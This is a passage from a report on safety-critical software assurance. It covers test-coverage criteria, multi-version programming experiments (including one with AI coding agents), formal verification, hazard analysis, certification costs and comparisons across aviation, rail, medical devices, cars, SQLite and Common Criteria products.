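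The structure of the code matters too. The autopilot example used earlier had the decision "(A or B) and C". A programmer could write this in two steps: first work out "A or B" and store the answer, then combine the stored answer with C. The program does exactly the same thing, but MC/DC now applies to each step separately, and three tests are enough:

| Test | A: sensor 1 works | B: sensor 2 works | C: autopilot engaged | Stored answer | Obey the autopilot? |
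|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | True | No |
| 3 | False | False | True | False | No |

Suppose a tool generates these tests from a correct design, but the programmer's code ignores sensor 2. The stored answer is wrong in test 2, but the autopilot is off in that test, so the final output is still correct and all three tests pass. When the decision is written on one line, MC/DC requires a test in which only sensor 2 works and the autopilot is on, which would catch the error. A tester could also catch it by checking the stored answer. Heimdahl and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers ask how the tests were generated and prefer tests that check intermediate values where the code is written in steps.

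They would keep MC/DC until someone develops a better method, but they worry about using tools instead of people to write tests. An engineer who writes tests by hand may notice that a requirement makes no sense, which they call "collateral validation". A tool that only has to reach every condition won't. They knew of too few studies to say how much this matters. If people notice many errors this way, a firm could automate its testing, meet every objective of the standard and still end up with worse software.

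### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

The safety standards also rely on independence. DO-178C requires different people to write and check the most critical code, and some railway systems compare the outputs of two separately written programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently.

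Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

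Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs if failures were independent.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, the program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students measured the angle at one of the points, and more than one forgot that it can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The specification was clear, so better wording would not have prevented the error. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

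Using several versions still reduced failures. According to figures in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a single version failed on average on one input in about 1,400, while a majority vote of three failed on one in 25,000. Based on the individual failure rates, a vote of three would have failed on only about one input in 900,000 if the versions had failed independently.

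### The dispute over Knight and Leveson's result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of using several versions, and several of his former students disagreed with Knight and Leveson's result. They said that Knight and Leveson had used a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers, tested the versions too little and failed to control communication between the programmers. In their own experiment, six teams wrote flight-control software, and of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. They concluded that a more disciplined process could produce versions that fail independently.

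In their reply, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA experiment had counted identical faults, not joint failures. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as often happened in their own experiment, so counting identical faults can't establish that failures are independent. They also noted that the UCLA teams had worked from a 64-page specification that settled many design choices, which left less room for the versions to differ. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had tested their programs beforehand. A NASA-led experiment with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs also found that failures were not independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it.

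Knight and Leveson have the better argument on the narrow question of independence, since none of the critics' experiments had tested it. The critics might still be right that a stricter process reduces the number of shared faults, but Knight and Leveson said nobody had run a controlled experiment on this. They also accepted that their programs were small (327 to 1,004 lines), that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the result might not apply to other problems.

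Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also criticized the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors, because versions that fail in different ways produce no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. They are right about an aircraft in flight, which needs the output. Railway signalling is different, because the signals can turn red whenever two programs disagree. The danger there is that both programs wrongly allow a train to proceed, and a count of all joint failures overstates that risk.

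In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. The Shape of Code reports that they obtained 69 versions, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, from agents made by five companies. They gave the agents no chance to correct the 21 versions that failed the acceptance test. Again, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts:

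| Language | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

The nearly identical totals suggest that the same inputs caused versions in all three languages to fail. Using different vendors and languages is therefore not enough to make the failures of AI-written programs independent, at least on this problem. The individual failure rates look much lower than in 1986, but so did the rates in later experiments with human programmers.

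Joint failures also affect how much an independent tester can add. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They think people who write tests may make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If so, a separate tester will still catch many errors, but fewer of the ones that most people would make.

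### Field evidence on formal methods

Mathematical proof doesn't rely on different people making different mistakes, at least once the specification is right, but most of the evidence on how well it works in industry comes from the companies that use it. Heimdahl and colleagues describe how the avionics maker Rockwell Collins wrote formal models of its requirements and design and checked one against the other until the design was essentially free of faults. Testing the finished software then revealed almost no problems. When requirements changed late in the project, the engineers could correct the models and rerun the proofs. Otherwise, they might have had to rewrite thousands of tests.

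Airbus and Dassault Aviation replaced some tests of individual units of code with proofs, and both found this worthwhile, according to the same report. These cases show that skilled firms can use proofs on real aircraft projects, but not how many faults the firms would have left in the software without them, because nobody built a comparable system without proofs.

Heimdahl and colleagues also warn that wrong assumptions or an oversimplified model can give engineers misleading results. Ladkin makes a similar point in *The Use of Formal Methods*. A company could assign the proof of its design to a summer intern who is still learning the tool and then say that it had used formal methods, as the industrial safety standard recommends, but an assessor would have little reason to trust the result.

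DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a tougher trial in the 2010s, asking professional attackers to break into drones. At first they took control easily. Engineers then rebuilt critical parts of the software, proved some of them correct, and ran them on seL4, a small operating-system core whose code had been mathematically proved to match its specification. In a later test on Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter, the attackers had six weeks and more access than a real enemy would. According to the programme, they could take over a less critical part of the system but could not reach the flight controls from there.

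This is better evidence than a company's report on its own project, because the attackers were trying to make the software fail and had succeeded against the earlier version. But the engineers had also redesigned the system to isolate its parts from one another, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. It also doesn't show how often the software would fail in ordinary use, where a wrong requirement could crash the helicopter even if the software resisted every attack.

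### Finding faults in the requirements

Most failures of flight software come from its requirements, so a method that finds mistakes in the requirements could matter more than better testing. Heimdahl and colleagues compared two ways of looking for hazards. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, they map which people and devices control which others, then ask whether an accident could follow if a command is missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon.

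The test case was a specification NASA published in 2003 for a flight guidance system, which tells the pilot or autopilot how to steer. The analysts considered one hazard, that the aircraft flies above or below the altitude the pilot has selected. Using STPA, they found about three times as many safety problems in the requirements as the specification's writers had found earlier with a fault tree. For example, the lamp showing that the autopilot was on responded to the command to switch the autopilot on, so it could light up even if the autopilot had not engaged. The analysts recommended that the autopilot report its actual state.

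The comparison favoured STPA in several ways:

- Leveson, who invented the method, co-wrote the report, and the company that did the work, Safeware Engineering, was not a neutral judge.
- The specification described no real aircraft and deliberately left out some functions, including the detection of faults, so it was easy to find gaps in it.
- The comparison counted problems without weighing how dangerous each one was.
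- It covered one hazard in one system, and different people did the two analyses years apart.

Fault trees are also partly designed to calculate how likely an accident is from component failure rates. A method that finds more missing requirements could therefore supplement them without replacing them. Heimdahl and colleagues wanted to try STPA next on a real aircraft project, alongside the usual safety assessment.

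A later project sponsored by the FAA came closer to that. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe how specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the UN's aviation agency learned the method and applied it to real systems that other teams had already analysed in the standard way. The organisers then compared both sets of findings with safety problems that had emerged in service, which neither group had known about. The specialists found real flaws that the other teams had missed and recommended adding STPA to safety assessments.

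Withholding the known problems made this a fairer test than the 2016 comparison. But the conclusions rest largely on the specialists' opinions rather than a count of the faults each method found or missed. Thomas had written a handbook on STPA with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. Most of the specialists also believed STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but the accident reports had been public for years by then.

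## What the regimes cost

A company that builds safety-critical software pays for engineers' time, tests, records and assessors, and it loses income while it waits for approval. Its customers may also get slower improvements and a smaller choice of suppliers. Little information about these costs is public. Heimdahl and colleagues, who looked for cheaper ways to assure aircraft software, found that avionics makers keep their effort figures secret.

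### How far to trust the figures

The most reliable cost figures come from single projects where someone counted the people and the lines of code. The two best-known projects, the Space Shuttle's flight software and the seL4 operating-system kernel, were unusual, and the teams that did the work supplied most of the numbers. Government agencies publish the assumptions behind their impact assessments, but they write the assessments before anyone has spent the money. Survey results depend on who responds and who pays for the survey.

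Toolmakers and consultants, who have something to sell, publish most of the other figures. Esterel Technologies, whose tool generates code from a model of the software, claimed that customers could save 60% of their development costs. It counted 20% for hand coding, 30% for unit tests and 10% for some of the later tests. Heimdahl and colleagues thought this unrealistic because, in their view, coding takes only about 5% of the effort on such projects. A model precise enough to generate code is also a program, so someone still has to test it as thoroughly as the standard demands.

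### Aircraft software by level

In a blog post, the software safety engineer Philip Koopman reproduced figures for the lines of code that developers complete per day at each level of DO-178B (Koopman, 2018, *Cost of highly safety critical software*). A report for Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, had labelled the figures "industry experience". The last two columns below assume that the figures are per engineer and that each engineer works 220 days a year at an annual cost of $200,000.

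| Level | Lines per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 38–152 | $7.6–30 million |
| B | 8–20 | 23–57 | $4.5–11 million |
| C | 15–40 | 11–30 | $2.3–6.1 million |
| D | 25–64 | 7–18 | $1.4–3.6 million |

On these figures, Level A software costs five to eight times as much as Level D. Koopman adds that good teams writing important software that isn't life-critical produce up to 16 lines a day, which is within the range for Level B. The Eurocontrol report also contained less pessimistic cost models.

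AFuzion, a certification consultancy, gives a much smaller spread based on its work on drones. It estimates that Level D costs 15% more than Level E, Level C 35% more than Level D, Level B 10% more than Level C, and Level A 5% more than Level B. These increases compound to make Level A only 56% more expensive than Level D. Part of the difference may arise because AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* takes reasonably good commercial software as its baseline. AFuzion also has a commercial incentive to keep its estimates low, since high ones could deter customers.

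The two sources disagree most about the cost of moving from Level B to Level A. AFuzion puts the increase at 5%, whereas the Eurocontrol figures suggest that the cost roughly doubles. German's comparison found no significant difference in anomalies between the two levels, which would be much more troubling if the Eurocontrol figures are right.

Other vendors give overall estimates. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* puts the extra cost of meeting the standard at 25% to 40%. Synopsys, which sells a static analysis tool, estimates $25 to $100 per line and up to twice that for the most critical code.

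### The Space Shuttle and seL4

NASA spent about $200 million on the Shuttle's original software, ten times its first estimate, partly because it changed the requirements more than 2,000 times before the first flight in 1981. If the program already had the 420,000 lines it had in the 1990s, the cost was about $480 per line, not adjusted for inflation.

Charles Fishman reported in *Fast Company* that a group of 260 people worked on the Shuttle's flight software, and that its last 11 versions had 17 errors in total, whereas a commercial program of similar complexity would have about 5,000 (Fishman, 1996, *They Write the Right Stuff*). To let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, the group had to change 6,366 lines of code, and the specification for that change ran to 2,500 pages. The group also maintained another 1.4 million lines on the ground, which were used to build, test and simulate the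 flight software (National Research Council, 1996, *Statistical Software Engineering*).

C2 Wiki, a programmers' website, summarizes the article in *They Write The Right Stuff* and puts the annual budget at $35 million. Nelson's *Survey of Software Assurance Techniques for Highly Reliable Systems* (2004) counts 22 releases between 1981 and 1999, each with about 45,000 changed lines. If the budget was similar throughout, each changed line cost about $640. That figure is rough because it relies on one year's budget from a secondary source.

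NASA also paid a separate contractor $3.2 million a year to check the work independently. The Shuttle programme decided to stop this, but the checking continued after a National Academies committee considered whether it should. Nelson reports that the contractor raised almost 800 issues between 1988 and mid-1999. That is about $44,000 per issue, if the annual cost stayed the same. About a third of the issues were mismatches between the software and its documents, and few of the rest would have endangered a crew. Whether the checking was worth the money therefore depends on how many serious errors it prevented, which cannot be worked out from the total.

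The seL4 team spent about 25 person-years on the design, code and proofs, including new tools and research, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel. At $200,000 per person-year, that is about $575 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines. The group thinks it could repeat the work in under 10 person-years, or less than $230 per line. It compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high grade under the Common Criteria, the security scheme that Anderson criticised.

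Proving software correct still costs more than ordinary programming. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by a member of the project, puts verified code at two to three times the cost of low-assurance software. The proof that the kernel matches its specification has more than 20 lines for each line of code, almost all written by hand.

### Medical devices, trains and cars

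The usual figures for medical devices come from a 2010 survey of more than 200 American companies by the device entrepreneur Josh Makower and colleagues. Companies reported spending an average of about $31 million to take a product from concept to 510(k) clearance, which rests on comparison with an existing device. They attributed $24 million of that to FDA requirements. For premarket approval, the figures were $94 million in total and $75 million for FDA requirements. Trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists supported the survey, and companies with more complaints about the FDA may have been more likely to respond. The totals include clinical trials, some of which a careful company would run even if regulators did not require them, and the survey does not report software costs separately.

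The FDA's fees are a small part of the cost. In the 2025 financial year, the agency charged large companies $24,335 to review a 510(k) and $540,783 to review a premarket approval application. Duplicate rules may cost more. When the FDA replaced its own quality standard with the international one, it estimated that device makers would save roughly half a billion dollars a year.

American railways provide the best-documented case of an expensive mandate. In September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then required positive train control, which automatically stops a train before it can pass such a signal, on the main passenger lines and on lines that carry the most dangerous chemicals. The deadline was the end of 2015, but the railways did not finish until December 2020. The industry's estimates of the cost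 add up to roughly $15 billion.

The Federal Railroad Administration's 2010 assessment estimated that positive train control would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits of $440 million to $674 million. The expected costs were about 20 times the benefits, but Congress had required the system. Most of the money went on radios, trackside equipment and fitting out locomotives, so the spending was for a safety system rather than for assuring software. In December 2017, during the delay, three people died when a train took a bend too fast at DuPont, Washington. The NTSB found that positive train control would have prevented the accident.

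No sound cost figure seems to exist for ISO 26262, the car standard. Solcept, a Swiss engineering firm, collected published estimates. In one of them, ASIL B software costs 40% more than carefully developed but uncertified safety software, and ASIL D software costs a further 30% more. But the consultant who made that estimate treated ASIL D as equivalent to Level B in aircraft, so it may reflect aviation costs more than car costs.

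### The cost per passenger journey

Suppose a flight computer runs 100,000 lines of Level A code and assurance costs $200 per line, the top of Synopsys's range, for a total of $20 million. Rushby's example fleet of 100 airliners flies ten million hours in its lifetime. If each flight lasts two hours and carries 150 passengers, the fleet provides 750 million passenger journeys, and the assurance costs under three cents per journey. Because the manufacturer pays before the first flight, interest at 7% would raise this to about seven cents. Ten such computers on each aircraft would raise it to 70 cents.

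The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out interest. The helicopters make 300 flights a year for 20 years with four people on board. In the weekly cases, engineers update the airliner's software every week for 33 years.

| Case | Assurance cost | Journeys | Cost per journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 airliners, one version | $20 million | 750 million | 2.7 cents |
| 50 small helicopters, one version | $20 million | 1.2 million | $17 |
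| 100 airliners, weekly updates, rechecking only the 1% of code that changes | $363 million | 750 million | 48 cents |
| 100 airliners, weekly updates, rechecking everything | $34 billion | 750 million | $46 |

Assurance costs the same however many people use the software, so the cost per user is low for an airliner and high for a helicopter. For software that changes often, the cost depends mainly on how much of the old evidence still applies after each change. Engineers can keep most of it if they can show that a change affects only a small, isolated part of the program. If they can't, updating the software weekly costs as much as assuring a new program every week. The checking also takes longer than a week under all of these regimes today.

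### Measured savings

Heimdahl and colleagues estimate that checking may take 50% to 70% of the development effort for critical software, so most savings would have to come from there. They studied two groups of companies that had cut these costs.

Rockwell Collins saved money by finding mistakes in the requirements before anyone wrote the code. One requirement was that pressing a switch must select the mode in which the autopilot follows a chosen heading. A tool that checks every possible state of a model found that this might not happen if a more important event arrived at the same moment, or if the pilot pressed the switch on the standby side of the system. The engineers rewrote the requirement to cover both cases. They did not ask the FAA to accept proofs in place of any tests, so the savings came entirely from redoing less work after testing.

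Airbus and Dassault Aviation replaced unit tests with proofs. They saved nothing when they first applied the method to a piece of software, because engineers had to write each unit's requirements in mathematical form and justify their assumptions. They saved only when the software changed and engineers had no tests to rewrite, which is an advantage for software that needs frequent updates.

Neither case comes with a percentage, and Heimdahl and colleagues found few unbiased publications on whether formal verification pays.

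Developers can also save money by assuring less code. In the Little Bird helicopter trial, engineers put unverified programs, including a whole Linux system, in compartments that the formally verified seL4 kernel kept apart from the critical software. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 project, Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding, and the approach can cost less than traditional testing. Compartments protect only against dangers that separation can prevent, so a wrong command from a program allowed to send commands would still get through.

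### Slow updates and few suppliers

Nelson reports that developers worked on a Shuttle software release for about eight months, testers examined it for another eight, and another year could pass before it flew. Because any change might introduce an error, NASA often left harmless faults alone until it had a more important reason to open that part of the program. Some changes waited more than 3,000 days. This was sensible for a spacecraft, but the same caution would leave a known security hole open for years in software connected to the internet.

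Certification can also delay new technology. Aviation Today's *Safety Critical* reports that a Collins Aerospace helicopter cockpit display, the first to seek full civil approval for a processor with several cores working at once, was still awaiting approval after three and a half years. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification had for the first time cost Rockwell Collins more than developing the product, because cockpits had become more connected and each country's authority wanted its own approval.

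High fixed costs also favour large suppliers. If two firms each spend $20 million on assurance and one sells ten times as many units, its assurance cost per unit is a tenth of its rival's. Railway signalling has few large suppliers, and in 2019 the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom partly to protect competition in that market. Assurance is only one reason there are so few, because railways also keep signalling for decades and prefer suppliers that will still exist when it needs repair.

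### Safety equipment that small aircraft went without

Certification can make flying more dangerous if it makes useful equipment too expensive. The most common cause of fatal accidents in small private aircraft is loss of control, often because the pilot lets the angle of attack grow until the wing stalls. An angle-of-attack indicator warns the pilot of an approaching stall. Airliners and military jets had long carried these indicators, but few owners of small aircraft fitted them, partly because approval made them expensive.

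Suppose 10,000 small aircraft have ten such crashes a year, and a working indicator would prevent a third of them. A fully certified model that works 99.99% of the time, but that only 5% of owners can afford, prevents one crash every six years. A cheaper model that works 99% of the time and that half of owners buy prevents about ten in the same period. The cheaper model saves more people even though it fails a hundred times as often. These figures are for an indicator that goes blank when it fails. False readings could cause crashes, as they did on the 737 MAX.

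The FAA came to accept this reasoning. Its guidance for the smallest single-engine aircraft allows a catastrophic failure once per million hours, a thousand times as often as for airliners, and accepts Level C software where an airliner would need Level A. By the Eurocontrol figures, the lower level cuts the cost of the software by two-thirds or more. In 2014, the FAA let makers of angle-of-attack indicators certify by letter that their product met an industry standard. Two years later, it extended a simplified approval to other safety equipment that the rules do not require. Owners could then buy much cheaper instruments, but nobody seems to have measured how many accidents this prevented.

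Uncertainty about the rules is itself a burden because it makes costs hard to estimate. *Autonomous Flight Rules Concept* studies what it would cost aircraft owners to take over from controllers the job of keeping clear of other traffic. It could give only ranges for equipment costs, partly because nobody knew what level of certification the equipment would need.

### What the avoided failures are worth

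Makers recover some of the money they spend on assurance. John Munson, a computer scientist whom Fishman interviewed, estimated that 80% of the cost of ordinary software comes after the first version, as programmers correct their mistakes. The Shuttle group found 85% of its errors before formal testing began, when they were cheaper to fix.

The larger benefit is preventing accidents. For 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $13.2 million, so a crash that kills 150 people costs society about $2 billion, before counting the aircraft. The $20 million spent on the airliner's flight computer therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one such crash in the fleet's lifetime by one percentage point. For the helicopter, the same spending would have to lower the chance of a crash that kills all four people on board by 38 percentage points. The FAA's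 milder rules for small aircraft are consistent with this arithmetic.

The FAA and the railways can count what they spend on assurance, but nobody knows how much it lowers the chance of a crash. The benefit could therefore be anywhere from nothing to many times the cost.

The 737 MAX grounding had cost Boeing about $20 billion by late 2020, a thousand times the assurance cost in the example. The mistake was in Boeing's safety assessment, so spending more on checking the code would not have helped. Correcting the assessment before the aircraft flew would have cost little. Boeing risked losing those billions before the crashes too, but that risk did not lead it to have the software compare the two sensors already on the aircraft.

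## Which features of these industries made the regimes work

Stricter checks go with better software records across the four industries, but so do other features. Cases where strictly regulated software was unreliable, or lightly regulated software was reliable, can narrow down which features matter.

### Reliable software without a mandate

SQLite is a database program built into other software, including phone apps and web browsers, to store data. It is free and no regulator approves it, but its developers test it to MC/DC, which aviation rules require only for Level A software. The developers say that in 2023 the program had about 156,000 lines of code and 590 times as much test code. To check how it handles running out of memory, a test makes the program's first request for memory fail, then repeats the operation with the second request failing, and so on until the operation finishes.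 Other tests simulate a power cut while the program is writing data, then check that it either completed the change or undid it entirely.

SQLite's *Quality Management* plan is modeled on DO-178B, an aircraft software standard. Of the records the standard requires, the developers kept those they thought improved quality and left out much of the paperwork. They treat the project's documentation as the requirements, and their tools list the tests that check each requirement. They release a new version five or six times a year.

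The developers report very high reliability in the field, but the evidence is their own and they give no failure rate. Their claim to MC/DC also rests on a looser measure than an aircraft assessor might accept. They check that the tests take both directions at every branch in the machine code, and they add checks for one special kind of decision. They say this is nearly equivalent to MC/DC in C, but there are exceptions. For the autopilot decision, tests can take every branch both ways and still miss a program that ignores sensor 2, just as the three tests of the two-step version did.

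Full coverage also left bugs behind. In 2014 a new kind of fuzzer appeared, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and keeps varying the ones that make the program do something new. Fuzzers found crashes and a few wrong answers in SQLite. The developers explain that MC/DC discourages defensive code because no test can reach code that guards against situations that should never arise. Such code helps against malicious inputs, so they now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing. German recommended static analysis for aircraft software, but SQLite's developers introduced more bugs while silencing its warnings than it found.

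SQLite's developers think this much testing is probably not worth the cost for a typical application, but is worth it for a program so widely used. This fits with the fact that assurance costs the same however many people benefit. The developers adopted much of DO-178B without any law requiring it, but they borrowed those practices from regulated aviation, so their example doesn't show that such practices would exist without it.

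The American telephone network is an older example. By the early 1990s software ran the exchanges that connected calls, and no authority had to approve it before installation. Richard Kuhn of the US standards agency NIST analysed the large outages of 1992 to 1994. He found that the network was available about 99.999% of the time, which allows roughly five minutes of downtime a year, and that software faults caused only about 2% of the service time customers lost. He partly credited exchanges that tested themselves and recovered automatically. The network could still fail badly. In January 1990, one misplaced instruction in an update caused AT&T's long-distance exchanges to disable one another for nine hours, and about half the calls failed. Competition did not produce the network's reliability, since AT&T had built much of it as a monopoly whose regulators let it recover its spending through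 customers' bills.

### Certified products that were no more secure

The Common Criteria scheme for security products, by contrast, has a written standard, accredited evaluators and a powerful customer. According to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), American government networks that carried sensitive information had to use evaluated products.

According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), commercial products rarely went above the fourth of the scheme's seven levels of assurance. The vendor usually hired a contractor to write the required documents and tests, and a separate team, often from another department of the same contractor, reviewed them. The vendor could often leave troublesome features out of the evaluated version, and a product could pass even though the evaluators did not understand in depth how it worked.

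Microsoft's experience is a rough test of whether evaluation makes software more secure. The company spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated at the fourth level, which took until about three years after the product went on sale. Attackers and researchers found many security holes in it both before and after the evaluation ended. For the later Windows Server 2003, Microsoft listed likely attacks during development and ran static analysis on the code. Even before anyone had evaluated it, that version had about half as many critical security holes. A member of the committee that wrote the report took part in this work at Microsoft, so the account is not independent. Counts of security holes also depend on how hard people look for them. But in a comparison of database products, one that had passed several evaluations similarly showed more holes than one that had passed none.

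The National Research Council attributes the problem to evaluators checking security features such as access controls, while attackers look for a mistake anywhere in the program. The committee likened this to judging a building's security by inspecting its door locks. The criticism applies mainly to the lower evaluation levels. Many smartcard makers completed the fifth level, but only seven of more than 400 other evaluated products reached that level or higher. Demanding evaluations are more practical for smartcards because they have a narrow job.

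Vendors had little faith in the Common Criteria evaluation process. A Symantec manager told Route Fifty, "We're just going through the motions." Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, defends the scheme as flawed but better than the alternatives. He cites research by Richard Smith, a former evaluation engineer, who found that companies sought evaluation for business rather than technical reasons.

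### Rushby's explanations

Rushby suggested six features of aviation, besides the content of its standard, that might explain its safety record. Some of them fit the other industries better than others.

He gives most weight to learning from experience. Investigators examine every accident and incident impartially, and their findings shape later standards. He worried that prosecutions in some countries were putting this at risk. Railways investigate serious accidents similarly. Medical device failures were reported much less reliably. The National Research Council cites a 1986 government study of more than 1,000 device failures, over a third of which could have caused death or serious injury. Only 1% of the failures had been reported to the FDA. Congress has since tightened the reporting rules, but software is still difficult to investigate, because a failed program leaves no broken part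 and its maker may be the only one with the expertise to examine it. SQLite has no official investigators, but its developers don't count a bug as fixed until they have added a test that would have revealed it. The habit of learning from each failure may therefore matter more than having official investigators.

Airliners are also broadly alike, and their designs change in steps years apart. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) treats these features as central to the extreme reliability of jets. He argues that tests and calculations cannot establish such reliability, and that manufacturers reached it by building large fleets of nearly identical aircraft, keeping the designs stable and correcting what went wrong in service. Nuclear reactors have a similar kind of regulator and similar calculations, but there are too few of them, in too many designs, for service experience to improve them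 as much. The comparison concerns whole machines, not their software, but it suggests that a strict regulator can't substitute for experience.

Similarity is not enough, because cars are also much alike and their makers keep recalling them for software faults. Slow change isn't always necessary. SQLite changes several times a year, but its developers can rerun millions of tests after each change, whereas nobody can repeat years of flying after each update to an airliner.

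A few firms with long experience make aircraft systems, and Rushby expected them to follow a standard's intention as well as its wording. The FDA estimated in 2006 that about 15,000 manufacturers made medical devices, and it warned that small ones might not recognise a safety problem. But the small number of aircraft firms may be partly a result of regulation, since one of the possibilities that Graydon and Holloway list is that a standard works by keeping incompetent firms out.

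Airbus and Boeing also work closely with their suppliers, so problems between two systems are less likely to be missed. RATP did the same on line 14 in Paris. On the Cambrian line, Network Rail accepted signalling software that had no safety case, and the speed restrictions disappeared. Hospitals often connect equipment from many makers, with no company responsible for the whole system. In 2005, a computer virus disrupted radiotherapy machines in Merseyside, England.

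Having inspectors inside the firm is the weakest of the six explanations. Railways rely on outside assessors and also have a good record, while American carmakers check their own vehicles and have a worse one. At Boeing, the insiders knew about the danger of MCAS and did not tell the FAA.

### Other features that might matter

Engineers can verify a program only against a written requirement. A signalling system must never let two trains onto the same stretch of track. A database must return the answers its documentation promises, and SQLite's developers also compare its answers to 7.2 million queries with those of four other database products. "Resist every attack" is not that kind of requirement, because a designer might not anticipate every attack. For example, attackers have extracted secrets from smartcards by measuring small changes in the cards' electricity use. Safe driving is also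 hard to specify completely, although parts of it, such as a car's maximum braking force, are not hard to specify.

Makers can learn from failures only if people notice them and trace them to the software. People notice a plane crash or a dead telephone line at once, but a patient who dies after a radiation overdose may seem to have died of the disease. Even when people notice a failure, they may blame the user. In Panama in 2001, radiotherapy software accepted invalid data without a warning, and patients received overdoses. The therapists who had entered the data later stood trial for criminal negligence.

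Liability gives makers a reason to prevent failures. Software licences usually disclaim it, and the National Research Council thinks software that comes with such a disclaimer should not be considered dependable. The contrast between British and American cash machines also suggests that liability can work when it falls on the right party. But carmakers pay for injuries too, and their software record is weak, while SQLite is reliable even though its developers give it away without a warranty. Liability can also discourage useful products, because a firm is more likely to face a claim for a system that hurts someone than for a safer system it never sold.

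In American law, liability and strict review partly replace each other. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval protects a medical device's maker from most state-law claims that the design was unsafe. Cleared devices generally lack this protection. The most strictly reviewed devices therefore face weaker liability, so their recall rates can't show the separate effects of review and liability. New European Union rules will treat software as a product from December 2026, letting victims claim for harm from defects without proving negligence. Researchers will then be able to check whether the quality of software sold there changes.

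Some systems can fall back to a safe state, as when a train stops or SQLite undoes an unfinished change. Airliners in flight have no such state, yet their safety record is excellent. A safe state probably makes good results easier to achieve, since designers can deal with many faults by shutting the system down.

Finally, an authority that can keep a product off the market has leverage over its maker, but this power helps only if the assessors ask for evidence that reveals the dangerous faults. The FDA can keep most of the riskier medical devices off the market, and the American government could refuse to buy unevaluated security products, but neither power produced a record like aviation's.

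### The features compared

The entries below are rough judgements, and some industries vary a good deal internally.

| Feature | Aircraft | Railway signalling | Medical devices | Cars | SQLite | Telephone network | Common Criteria products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software record** | Strong | Strong, on thin data | Weaker | Weaker | Strong, by its makers' account | Strong | No better than unevaluated products |
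| Independent investigation of failures | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Partly | No |
| Similar products | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | One product | Yes | No |
| Change in slow steps | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Few, experienced makers | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Integrator close to suppliers | Yes | Usually | Varies | Partly | One maker | Yes | No |
| Inspectors inside the firm | Yes, in the US | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
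| Purpose that can be written down | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Visible, traceable failures | Yes | Yes | Often not | Partly | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Maker pays for harm | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Little | Rarely |
| Safe state | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
| Authority can keep it off the market | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In Europe | No | No | Only off some government networks |

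Among the four regulated industries, six features are associated with strong records: independent investigation, slow change, a small number of experienced makers, close integrators, a purpose that can be written down, and visible failures. SQLite has a strong record without official investigators or slow change, and the integrator feature does not apply to it. All the strong cases therefore share only experienced makers, a clear purpose and visible failures, which the weak cases have only in part.

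These cases can refute sweeping claims, but they are weak evidence of which feature caused a good record. SQLite and the telephone network are evidence that software can be very reliable without official approval before use, and the Common Criteria are evidence that official evaluation does not guarantee better software. But if a coin toss had decided whether each of the four industries had each of the eleven features, any one feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of being present in both strong industries and absent from both weak ones. The chance that at least one of the eleven would fit that pattern is about even.

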